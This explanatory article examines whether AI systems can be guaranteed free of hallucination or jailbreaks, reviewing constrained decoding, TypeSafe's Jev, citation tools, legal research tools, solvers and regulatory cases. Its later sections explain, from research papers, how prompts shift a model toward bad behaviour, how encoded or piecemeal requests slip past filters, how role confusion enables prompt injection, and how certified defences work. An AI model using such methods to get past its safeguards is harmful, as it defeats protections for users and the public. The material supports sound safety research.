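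For example, given a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program that always finishes can answer yes to every statement the axioms prove and no to every statement they refute, even if any response is allowed for the rest. For any program that always finishes, a technique of Kurt Gödel's can be used to write a statement G that amounts to "the program answers no to G". If the program answers no, a record of its run proves G, so it should have answered yes. If it answers yes or abstains, the record refutes G, so it should have answered no. Any error-free program that always finishes must therefore abstain on some questions that the axioms settle.

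A program that is allowed to run forever can do better, by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answering when it finds one. While it runs, the user can't know whether to keep waiting. Imamura also points out that the obstacle doesn't apply to some areas of mathematics. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can correctly decide whether any statement is true, though this doesn't mean that a deployed language model will.

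The theorems also don't apply to finite lists of questions, since a program can store the correct answers in a table. Real models accept prompts only up to some maximum length, so their possible prompts form a finite list, and neither diagonalisation nor Gödel's technique rules out a program that answers them all correctly. In practice, nobody could build one, because nobody knows all the answers or could store them.

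The database with a calculator is a good test of what the theorems together rule out, because it never gives a wrong answer if its entries are right.

| Result | How the database and calculator fare |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Fail, because most cases of "I don't know" count as errors |
| *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and Kalai and colleagues | Escape, because the system isn't calibrated |
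| Das and Srivastava | Escape, because new sums follow a rule and every other reply is a stored one |
| Karpowicz | Stay truthful by withholding knowledge when a question requires combining facts |
| Sikka and Sikka | Escape, by declining any task that would take too long |
| Imamura | Escape, because the system doesn't try to cover every settled question |

The theorems rule out a general system that answers every question correctly, so a developer who promises one is promising something impossible. A system that handles only a narrow range of questions, or often declines to answer, can still be free of hallucination unless the definition of hallucination counts "I don't know" as a falsehood. It will, however, repeat any mistakes in its sources.

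## Preventing hallucination by restricting what a model may answer

Developers who advertise a product that can't hallucinate have usually restricted its answers. They enforce a format, supply a fixed list of answers, tie each answer to a source, or withhold each answer until a checker accepts it. Each restriction makes some outputs impossible, though often not the ones a customer means by "hallucination".

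### Formats enforced token by token

A program that reads a model's answers usually needs them in a set format, such as JSON, which labels each value (`{"day": "Thursday"}`). Developers used to ask for the format in the prompt and throw away answers that didn't fit. Constrained decoding stops the model from producing those answers.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

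probability of token i = e^(z_i) ÷ (the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

Constrained decoding replaces the score of each forbidden token with minus infinity before the model picks a token. Since e^(−∞) is 0, a forbidden token has a probability of exactly 0. The probabilities of the allowed tokens keep their old proportions and are scaled up to sum to 1.

Suppose the owner of the inbox assistant asks when their dental appointment is, and the developer allows only a weekday, a comma and a time. The first step might look like this:

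| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| Thursday | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Friday | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Your | 0.10 | No | 0 |

If the model generates "Thursday", the software allows only a comma next, then only a time, and then only the special token that ends the answer. For formats with nested brackets, it also has to track which brackets are open. Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf showed in 2023 how to work out the allowed tokens for each position in advance, so that each step takes very little computation.

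The proof uses an invariant, like the proofs about the seL4 kernel. At every step, the text so far is the beginning of some well-formed answer. This is true of the empty text, every allowed token preserves it, and the end token becomes available only when the answer is complete. So every completed answer fits the format, whatever the prompt contains and however poorly the model was trained.

The guarantee applies only to completed answers. It is a safety property and doesn't include the liveness property that the model will finish. Most services limit the length of an answer, and a model that hits the limit halfway leaves something like `{"day": "Thurs`, which is a valid beginning but not valid JSON. OpenAI's documentation for an earlier JSON feature warned that the model could produce whitespace until it ran out of tokens.

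The format can also be wrong. A developer who describes a time as two digits, a colon and two digits has allowed 25:61. The software may also enforce a format incorrectly. In 2025 Saibo Geng and colleagues tested six constrained decoding systems on about 10,000 real JSON formats and found that some accepted output the format forbids. A developer can guard against this by running an ordinary validator on the finished answer. A validator alone gives the same guarantee as constrained decoding, that no malformed answer gets through. Constrained decoding mainly reduces the number of rejected answers.

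The largest gap is that a well-formed answer can be false. When OpenAI launched a constrained decoding feature in August 2024, it reported that its newest model matched complex formats in 100% of tests, compared with under 40% for an older model without the feature. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the model could still make mistakes in the values it filled in.

Masking can even cause a false answer. In the table, the model's most likely first word was "Sorry", perhaps because it was about to write that it couldn't find the appointment. The format doesn't allow that response, so the model names a day instead. Developers can avoid this by allowing "unknown" as an answer, a simple step that is easy to overlook.

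Constrained decoding can also change which of the allowed answers is most likely, a distortion that is harder to notice. Suppose the format allows only "Thursday, 14:00" and "Friday, 10:00". The model starts with "Thursday" 60% of the time, but it usually continues with "is no longer available" and writes ", 14:00" in only 5% of those cases. It starts with "Friday" 40% of the time and continues with ", 10:00" in 90% of those cases. Without the constraint, it would write the Thursday answer 3% of the time and the Friday answer 36% of the time, making Friday 12 times as likely. Under constrained decoding, it answers Thursday 60% of the time, because it picks the first word before the software blocks the words that would usually have followed. Kanghee Park and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and proposed a sampling method that gradually corrects it.

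### Jev and fixed lists of answers

A developer can go further and write out every possible answer in advance. On 15 September 2026 TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, launched Jev, a model that can only choose from answers written this way. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, announced in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev does not write text and "*can't* hallucinate". The claim attracted a lot of attention because he had previously worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.

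A developer sends Jev some material, called the state, and a set of questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types:

- **Choice** picks one option from a list that the developer supplies, and returns a probability for every option.
- **Score** places the state on an ordered scale, such as calm to furious, with a probability for each level.
- **Noul** estimates how likely a statement is to be true, as a number between 0 and 1.

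Choice and Score answers also carry a confidence value. Jev evaluates each question separately, so the answer to one doesn't affect another.

Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a real call about a customer-support ticket. The customer's payouts had bounced three times in a week with the error PAYOUT_REJECTED, and the customer had to pay two contractors by Friday.

| Question | Type | Jev's answer |
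|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle it: billing, technical, account or sales? | Choice | Billing, 0.97 |
| Does the customer need a reply today? | Noul | 0.89 |
| How frustrated is the customer, from calm (0) to angry (3)? | Score | Frustrated, 0.66; average level 2.34 |
| Is the customer asking for a refund? | Noul | 0.07 |

Jev can't send this ticket to a "payroll" team, because it only divides probability among the four teams in the request. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, concluded from 10,000 calls that Jev reads these probabilities directly from the model's internal representations, without generating text. TypeSafe hasn't published the design, but customers can reject any label that isn't on the list with two lines of their own code, so they don't have to trust the model or the company on this point.

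Jev can still pick the wrong team. The request described the billing team as handling payouts and the technical team as handling bugs and error messages. If a bug in the product caused the rejections, "billing" is a valid label but the wrong one, and no check on the label will find the mistake. The list can also make a right answer impossible. If a journalist wrote to ask for an interview, the probabilities for the four teams would still add up to 1, and one of the teams would get the message. The developer has to add an option such as "none of these", as with "unknown" in an enforced format.

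The guarantee also depends on how a developer uses the model. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) reports a limit of 255 options for each Choice question. That is enough for the alphabet, the digits and some punctuation, so a developer who repeatedly asked Jev for the next character could get it to spell out a court case that never happened.

### What TypeSafe promised and what testers found

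TypeSafe AI's home page has the heading "Zero Hallucinations", but the text below it explains only that every decision comes with a confidence estimate. The company's notes are more careful. According to *Jev* (Cornelißen, 2026), they state that the zero in TypeSafe's chart of hallucinations was not measured and follows from forcing every answer to fit the format. Cornelißen concludes that the promise concerns the form of an answer, not whether it is true.

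Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, calls "no hallucinations" in such a system "close to a definitional guarantee". *The rise and fall of Jev hype* (Ewerlöf, 2026) describes Jev as basically a general-purpose classifier. People wouldn't normally say that a spam filter hallucinates when it misfiles an email, so TypeSafe's usage isn't absurd. But by the definition Kalai and colleagues use, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, and sending a technical fault to the billing team counts as one. A customer who reads "zero hallucinations" as "no false answers" has been misled.

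False answers are fairly common. Jev scored 67.8% across four kinds of office work in TypeSafe's own tests, as reported by Botmonster Tech, with scores ranging from 61.8% on processing invoices to 76.0% on customer service. This is a respectable result, since Claude Sonnet 5 got the same overall score at roughly 300 times the cost. The score measures agreement with the averaged answers of two larger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so Jev may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with them. TypeSafe also admits in its documentation that Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic, so it would be poor at judging which of two emails about an appointment is more recent.

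Almeida describes Jev's probabilities as calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 0.9 should be right about 90% of the time. Islam (2026) tested this in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, using a public set of messages with 77 possible labels. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. At that rate, a bank that acted automatically on 10,000 answers with a probability of 1.0 would get about 250 wrong.

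Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no vendor could do much better without seeing the customer's data. Jev might mark an ambiguous message as spam with a probability of 0.7. Nine in ten such messages may be spam at one company and only half at another, but Jev gives both companies the same number. Molas recommends treating the numbers as scores and adjusting them with labelled examples. This seems right, and it can take little labelling. Islam cut the error by a third using 50 labelled messages.

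Even perfect calibration wouldn't identify which answers are wrong. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* points out that calibrated probabilities give reliable estimates of average losses but may not help with deciding any single case. They still let a developer choose how many errors to accept and send doubtful cases to a person. Cornelißen similarly argues in Jev's favour that software can handle a well-formed wrong value with a calibrated probability much more easily than text that sometimes fails to parse.

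Other companies have adopted the same design, some with more modest wording. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* describes a product that classifies, scores and judges statements true or false, and lists "typed answers" as its first benefit. This benefit concerns the form of the answers, which the design can guarantee.

### Quotation by pointer

Many questions have no short list of possible answers, so developers have the model draw on documents instead. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This usually makes answers more accurate but doesn't guarantee that they are correct, because the model can misread the passages, ignore them or add claims of its own.

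Quotation by pointer does give a guarantee, because the model never writes the quotation:

1. Software splits each document into numbered sentences.
2. The model writes its answer and marks where a quotation belongs with a pointer, such as "document 2, sentence 4".
3. An ordinary program checks that the sentence exists and copies it into the answer.

Anthropic has offered a feature of this kind since January 2025 and guarantees in its documentation that the citations contain valid pointers to the documents supplied. If the copying program works and marks its quotations in a way the model can't imitate, every marked quotation occurs word for word in the stored document, so it is impossible for a marked quotation to be invented or to come from a document outside the collection.

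A real quotation can still support a false answer. In 2022 DeepMind described GopherCite, a model that used constrained decoding to copy its quotations exactly. When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. Although all the quotations were genuine, human raters judged the model's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation 80% of the time on one set of factual questions, and 67% on a set that needed longer explanations.

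Missing context causes subtler errors. A model that can only point to whole sentences cannot cut the word "not" out of one, but it can still leave out a later sentence or email that corrects the one it selected.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Lawyers need sources more than most people do, and several have embarrassed themselves by citing cases that ChatGPT made up. The large legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters responded with research tools that retrieve documents from their own databases. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025.

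The vendors' promises differed. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read literally, this means that every linked citation leads to a real document, which a publisher can guarantee by linking only to items in its database. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, its legal database, and by building in checks. That is a claim about the answers, which is much harder to support. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had gone further and said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", but the study didn't test that product.

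Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and preregistered them, publicly fixing the questions and the plan of analysis before running the tests. Some were ordinary research questions, some depended on a particular place or date, and some asked for simple facts about a case. Others contained a false premise, such as asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case in which she had joined the majority. The team put the questions to the tools in spring 2024 and graded each answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source for a claim the source didn't support. They counted a refusal, or a correct answer with no source, as incomplete.

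| Tool | Hallucinated | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 65% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 17% | About 20% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 33% | 42% |
| GPT-4, with no legal database | 43% | 49% |

With about 200 questions, chance alone could move the hallucination rates by five or six percentage points either way. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI mainly because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

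Most of the errors involved real documents. When asked about the standard for judging abortion laws, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from a 1992 Supreme Court case that the Court overruled in 2022. The case exists and a link to it works, so an answer like this is consistent with a literal reading of the LexisNexis promise. The Westlaw tool made a worse error by describing a provision that isn't in the federal bankruptcy rules. Retrieval had limited what the model was likely to write, but the model could still make things up.

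Thomson Reuters replied that its product was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the study, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately included difficult and misleading questions. LexisNexis replied that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. That is a fair reading of its advertisement, but few lawyers would have read it that closely.

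Both companies have since replaced or rebuilt these products around newer models, so the figures of 17% and 33% apply only to the 2024 versions. Later evidence suggests that legal tools have improved. In a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, 127 law students did legal tasks, and those using Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool, introduced about as many hallucinations as those using no AI. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported overall scores of 74% to 78% on legal research for three specialised tools and ChatGPT, compared with 69% for lawyers. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part.

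These results support the claim that the tools are useful, and perhaps more reliable than an unaided lawyer, but not that errors are impossible. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 over a brief with false citations, at least two of them to cases that don't exist. A lawyer had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini to outline the brief. It isn't clear which tool generated the fake cases. A firm that mixes a restricted tool with an unrestricted one loses whatever guarantee the restricted one had.

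### Answers that a checker has to accept

For some questions, a program can check the model's reasoning. The model writes its answer and a proof in a formal language, and the product shows the answer only if a proof checker such as Lean accepts the proof. Alternatively, the product translates the answer into logic and gives it to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. In July 2025, Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, told TechCrunch that Harmonic's Lean-based assistant, Aristotle, guarantees no hallucinations within quantitative reasoning.

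A clinic's policy of allowing free cancellation up to 24 hours before an appointment shows how a solver would work. A patient with an appointment at 14:00 on Friday asks whether they can cancel for free at 15:00 on Thursday, and a model drafts the answer "yes".

1. Someone has already translated the policy into logic: cancellation is free exactly when the notice is at least 24 hours.
2. A model translates the question into "the notice is 23 hours" and the draft answer into "cancellation is free".
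3. The solver finds that the three statements contradict one another.
4. The product withholds the draft.

If the solver works correctly, it blocks every answer that contradicts the translated policy and the translated facts. This is a much stronger guarantee than a valid format or a genuine quotation, because it covers logical inference.

The remaining risk is that the policy could be translated incorrectly. If someone had written it as "at least one day before", counting calendar days, Thursday would be one day before Friday, so the solver would correctly apply the rule it was given and accept "yes", even though the clinic would still charge the patient.

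Proof checkers have the same weakness, and their conventions can surprise people. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Suppose someone has €3 in an account and spends €5, and a model translates the balance as a natural number. Lean will accept a proof that the balance is €0, although the account is €2 overdrawn. Lean's main mathematical library also defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0, which is convenient for mathematicians but would mislead a schoolchild.

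Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service designed to address this problem, became generally available in August 2025. A model turns a company's written policy into logical rules, which staff can inspect and correct. When a chatbot drafts an answer, models translate the question and the answer into logic, and a solver checks them against the rules. The service reports when separate translations disagree and when the statements it received contradict each other. The customer's own code decides whether to release the answer.

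Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The solver is exact, so most errors presumably come from translation. Even at that rate, one verdict in a hundred could be wrong, and more could be if an attacker words questions to confuse the translator. The service also doesn't check any part of an answer that its rules don't cover, so a chatbot could state the cancellation policy correctly but invent the clinic's address.

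Developers can take the model out of the translation step by having people do it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs that Lean checked, after experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. That works for six problems a year, but not for a service that answers thousands of people an hour. As a compromise, developers can fix the translation in advance for a small set of questions. The clinic could offer a form with two boxes for dates and times, and compute the notice from those. No model would interpret anything, so the translation would be as reliable as the form, but patients could ask only the questions that the clinic had anticipated.

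### Enforcement against claims about accuracy

Regulators have mostly treated claims about hallucination as advertising, which must be truthful and supported by evidence. Texas brought the best-known case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses. At least four major Texas hospitals had given it patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%.

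The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. He announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that, for five years, it would either explain what any advertised accuracy measure means and how it calculates the figure, or hire an independent auditor to support the claim. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

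Pieces claimed that severe hallucinations were rare, which is a weaker claim than that they were impossible but still needs a great deal of evidence. By the rule of three, supporting a rate below one in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination, and someone has to check each one against the patient's record. A company that decides for itself which errors are severe can also lower the rate by changing the definition.

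The settlement binds only Pieces, but its terms are a reasonable test for other companies. TypeSafe's note that its zero follows from the enforced format would probably come close to meeting those terms, because it explains what the number means. Without the note, the heading on TypeSafe's home page would fall well short of them.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since acted against several broad claims about AI products. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its facial recognition had zero gender or racial bias. In January 2025 it announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million over allegedly false claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general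 text, little better than chance. None of these cases concerned hallucination, but a company equally needs evidence before it advertises a product as "hallucination-free".

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more prominent warnings about hallucination.

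## Whether a model can be made impossible to jailbreak

A product that picks from a fixed list of answers is hard to jailbreak, because its developer has read every answer it can give. A general chatbot has no such list, and its developer wants it to write almost anything a user asks for, except a small and vaguely bounded set of texts such as threats or instructions for making a weapon. Developers try to prevent those texts mostly by training the model to refuse and by filtering its prompts and answers.

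### Why a trained refusal leaves the answer possible

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. This lowers the scores of tokens that begin an answer but, unlike the masking in constrained decoding, never reduces their probability to exactly zero.

Many products discard a model's least likely tokens before picking one, so the unwanted answer may have no chance of appearing on a given prompt. But the probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so an answer that the model would never give to one wording may be quite likely after another, and the attacker chooses the wording. Developers can train on only a finite number of prompts, and they hope that refusal carries over to the rest. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that human attackers have routinely defeated models with near-perfect scores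 on safety benchmarks.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a theorem. For a behaviour such as politeness, they give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the trained model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Successful training makes α tiny, but a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component against the good one after a prompt s are

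α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is a hundred times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. Three sentences multiply the odds of the bad component by a million, to about even. After a fourth, the odds are about a hundred to one, and the model behaves almost entirely like the bad component.

The theorem has two main conditions. The bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. The two components must also remain distinguishable: on average, each new sentence drawn from P₋ must shift the logarithm of the odds towards P₋ by more than β. Some prompt then brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

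(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. Better training helps little, since making α a thousand times smaller adds only about 1.4 sentences when β is 5. Generating n answers and showing the best one adds (ln n)/β sentences.

The theorem requires a part of the model's probability distribution that stays bad under every prompt. This condition is stronger than it looks, because any distribution can be split into a worse part and a better part, but the worse part may not stay bad when the prompt changes. Nobody knows how to extract a part that does from a real model, so the experiments used a copy of the model fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in. The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights and prompts of unlimited length.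 A developer could cap prompt length, or block some outputs with a fixed rule, which in effect sets α to zero for those outputs. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt any claim that refusal training alone makes a model impossible to jailbreak.

### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter that judges a model's output by its meaning can work perfectly. When the output is a computer program and the filter must judge what the program does, Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory.

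Their second argument does cover outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, so "See you at noon on Thursday" could stand for any forbidden text. A filter with no information about which codes the user can decode has to block everything or nothing.

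The proof is correct, but its standard is extreme. People can agree that a sentence about Thursday stands for a particular forbidden text only if one of them already has that text, so they learn nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real users would need a code that works without already having the text. They also say this result doesn't strictly apply to a filter that reads the prompt along with the answer.

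The argument that permitted parts can be combined into a harmful whole is harder to answer. A school's homework assistant might refuse to write an essay but help with any single paragraph. A pupil who asks for five paragraphs in five separate sessions then has an essay, even though the filter correctly approved each part. This works whether the filter judges meaning or exact wording, because it only checks one paragraph at a time. In the extreme case, two permitted replies can encode any message, as dots and dashes do in Morse code.

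How much this matters depends on the user. The pupil has to know how an essay fits together, and someone who can obtain only single letters learns nothing unless they already know the text. But it does limit what a filter can guarantee. If a forbidden text is defined by its wording, it may be possible to prove that no single answer contains it, but generally not that no user can obtain it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as access control, which restricts who can reach what. They also describe a product that accepts only approved prompts and gives only approved answers. Its provider could in principle check every combination, but the product would be little more than a large lookup table.

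### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers usually want a filter that needs much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can have a gap that no training will close. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but can be solved only by a long computation that more computers cannot speed up. In a well-known design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes.

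The main theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. It states that for each such source, there is a model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The model has time to solve a puzzle contained in a prompt, but the filter doesn't, so it can't find out whether the puzzle contains anything harmful. A filter could block every harmful prompt by rejecting all prompts, but the theorem covers only filters that accept most innocent ones.

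Ball and colleagues argue that a developer who builds a filter as powerful as the model then has to show that the filter itself behaves well, and after doing so could use the filter in place of the model.

They prove a separate theorem about output filters, including filters more powerful than the model. For every model M, there is another model M′ and a standard of harm under which the outputs of M′ are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. Neither the model nor the filter has direct access to this standard. In the proof, the standard of harm is chosen to make the filter fail, much as Xu and colleagues chose the truth to make the model fail.

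Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model. The theorems show only that some models can't be protected this way, and even that depends on the unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. They don't show that any model on sale is one of those models, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency through a flaw that people had considered artificial. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will protect every model, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular filter will protect a particular model.

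### How a model identifies who is instructing it

The paper by Ye and colleagues, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, contains experiments but no proof that preventing jailbreaks is impossible. An MIT Technology Review article about the paper reported researchers as arguing that it is "impossible to make large language models fully secure", and Slashdot quoted the article that month in *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*.

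Chat software tags each piece of text with its role, such as the developer's instructions, the user's messages or data from a tool. Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether models keep track of these tags. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles, one role at a time. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the numbers inside the model. Because the text was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

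They next applied the probe to real user messages placed inside the tags for tool data. Across four models, it gave the "user" role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the "tool" role never more than 20%. The models apparently identified the speaker mainly by the style of the text, not the tags. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the success rate rose with this confusion about roles, from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

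This is good evidence of a structural weakness in the models tested, which had 20 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The paper lists as an open question whether a different design could keep roles apart. Ye also made a weaker claim than the headline, telling the magazine there was "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable.

A model that identified every speaker perfectly could still be jailbroken. For example, the owner of the inbox assistant could talk it into drafting a threat even if it correctly identified the owner as the user.

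### A certificate for images

None of these results prevents a guarantee over a smaller set of inputs. Researchers had already proved such guarantees for image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from any existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the original classifier gives them most often.

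Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels noisy copies "cat" with probability at least p_A, and gives each other label with probability at most p_B. An attacker changes the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. How large can r be before "cat" might no longer be the most likely label?

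The original classifier could be any function at all, so the proof looks for the worst one that fits these probabilities. Measure each noisy copy's position along the direction of the attacker's change, in units of σ. These positions follow a standard normal distribution before the change, and the change shifts them all by r/σ. The worst classifier says "cat" only for the lowest positions, because those are the ones that the shift makes rarest. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The cut-off must be at Φ⁻¹(p_A) to give "cat" its original probability. After the change,

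probability of "cat" ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning in the other direction,

probability of any other label ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ)

"Cat" is certain to win while the first bound exceeds the second. Since Φ always increases, this means Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, and solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one value by almost 0.64 without changing the label. If the attacker instead changed all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by the same amount, the guarantee would cover a change of about 0.0016 to each, less than half of one brightness step on an ordinary screen.

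Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images, and at a radius of 3 for 12%. Any of the remaining images may be certified with the wrong label, because the theorem guarantees only that the label won't change within the radius.

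Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from samples and issues the certificate at a stated confidence. The number of samples limits the certified radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. With only two labels, that gives a radius of about 3.8σ, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify at that confidence.

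### Certificates for prompts

Prompts are made of separate tokens, so you can't add a small amount of noise to a word. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) use a simpler method called erase-and-check. They assume that an attacker adds up to d tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. For each set of tokens the attacker might have added, their software makes a version of the prompt with those tokens erased. It then runs the filter on the original and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

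The proof relies on one of the shortened versions being exactly the attacker's original harmful request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the software also rejects the attacker's full prompt, whatever tokens were added.

The certificate applies only if the filter recognises the plain request as harmful. If it doesn't, the attacker may not need to add anything. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. On a benchmark of such requests, that rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller classifier trained on examples from the same benchmark. The guarantee covers every possible choice of the added tokens, but the 92% is a test result and may not hold for other requests. The certificate also doesn't cover a user who rewords a request until the filter misses it.

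The certificate is also defined in terms of tokens, while users type characters. Software may split the end of a request into different tokens depending on what follows it, and then no shortened version exactly matches the original request.

The cost rises steeply with the attacker's freedom. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which an attacker may have added 20, the software needs roughly this many runs of the filter:

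| Where the attacker may add tokens | Runs of the filter |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | 7 × 10^20 |

More runs also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" looks more harmful with its last four words erased. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version still classified 97% of harmless prompts correctly. That is respectable, but rejecting the other 3% would annoy the users of a busy product.

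Later certificates cover changes to existing tokens, but only a few at a time. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapted randomised smoothing to detectors of harmful requests. With GPT-4o as the detector, they certified its verdict against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. With a Llama detector and changes confined to a region at the end of the prompt, the average was 6.41.

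Better mathematics may extend these distances, but a small edit can change what a request means, so a text detector with a large certified radius must also flag many harmless requests. Changing one word turns "write a threat to my landlord" into "write a letter to my landlord", and a detector with a certified radius of one token around the first request must flag the second as well. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens can change a request's meaning entirely. Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because a small change to an image almost never turns a cat into a dog.

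Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a fixed number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because an attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from known attacks. The new guarantee is more believable, but a new kind of attack might not match the estimate.

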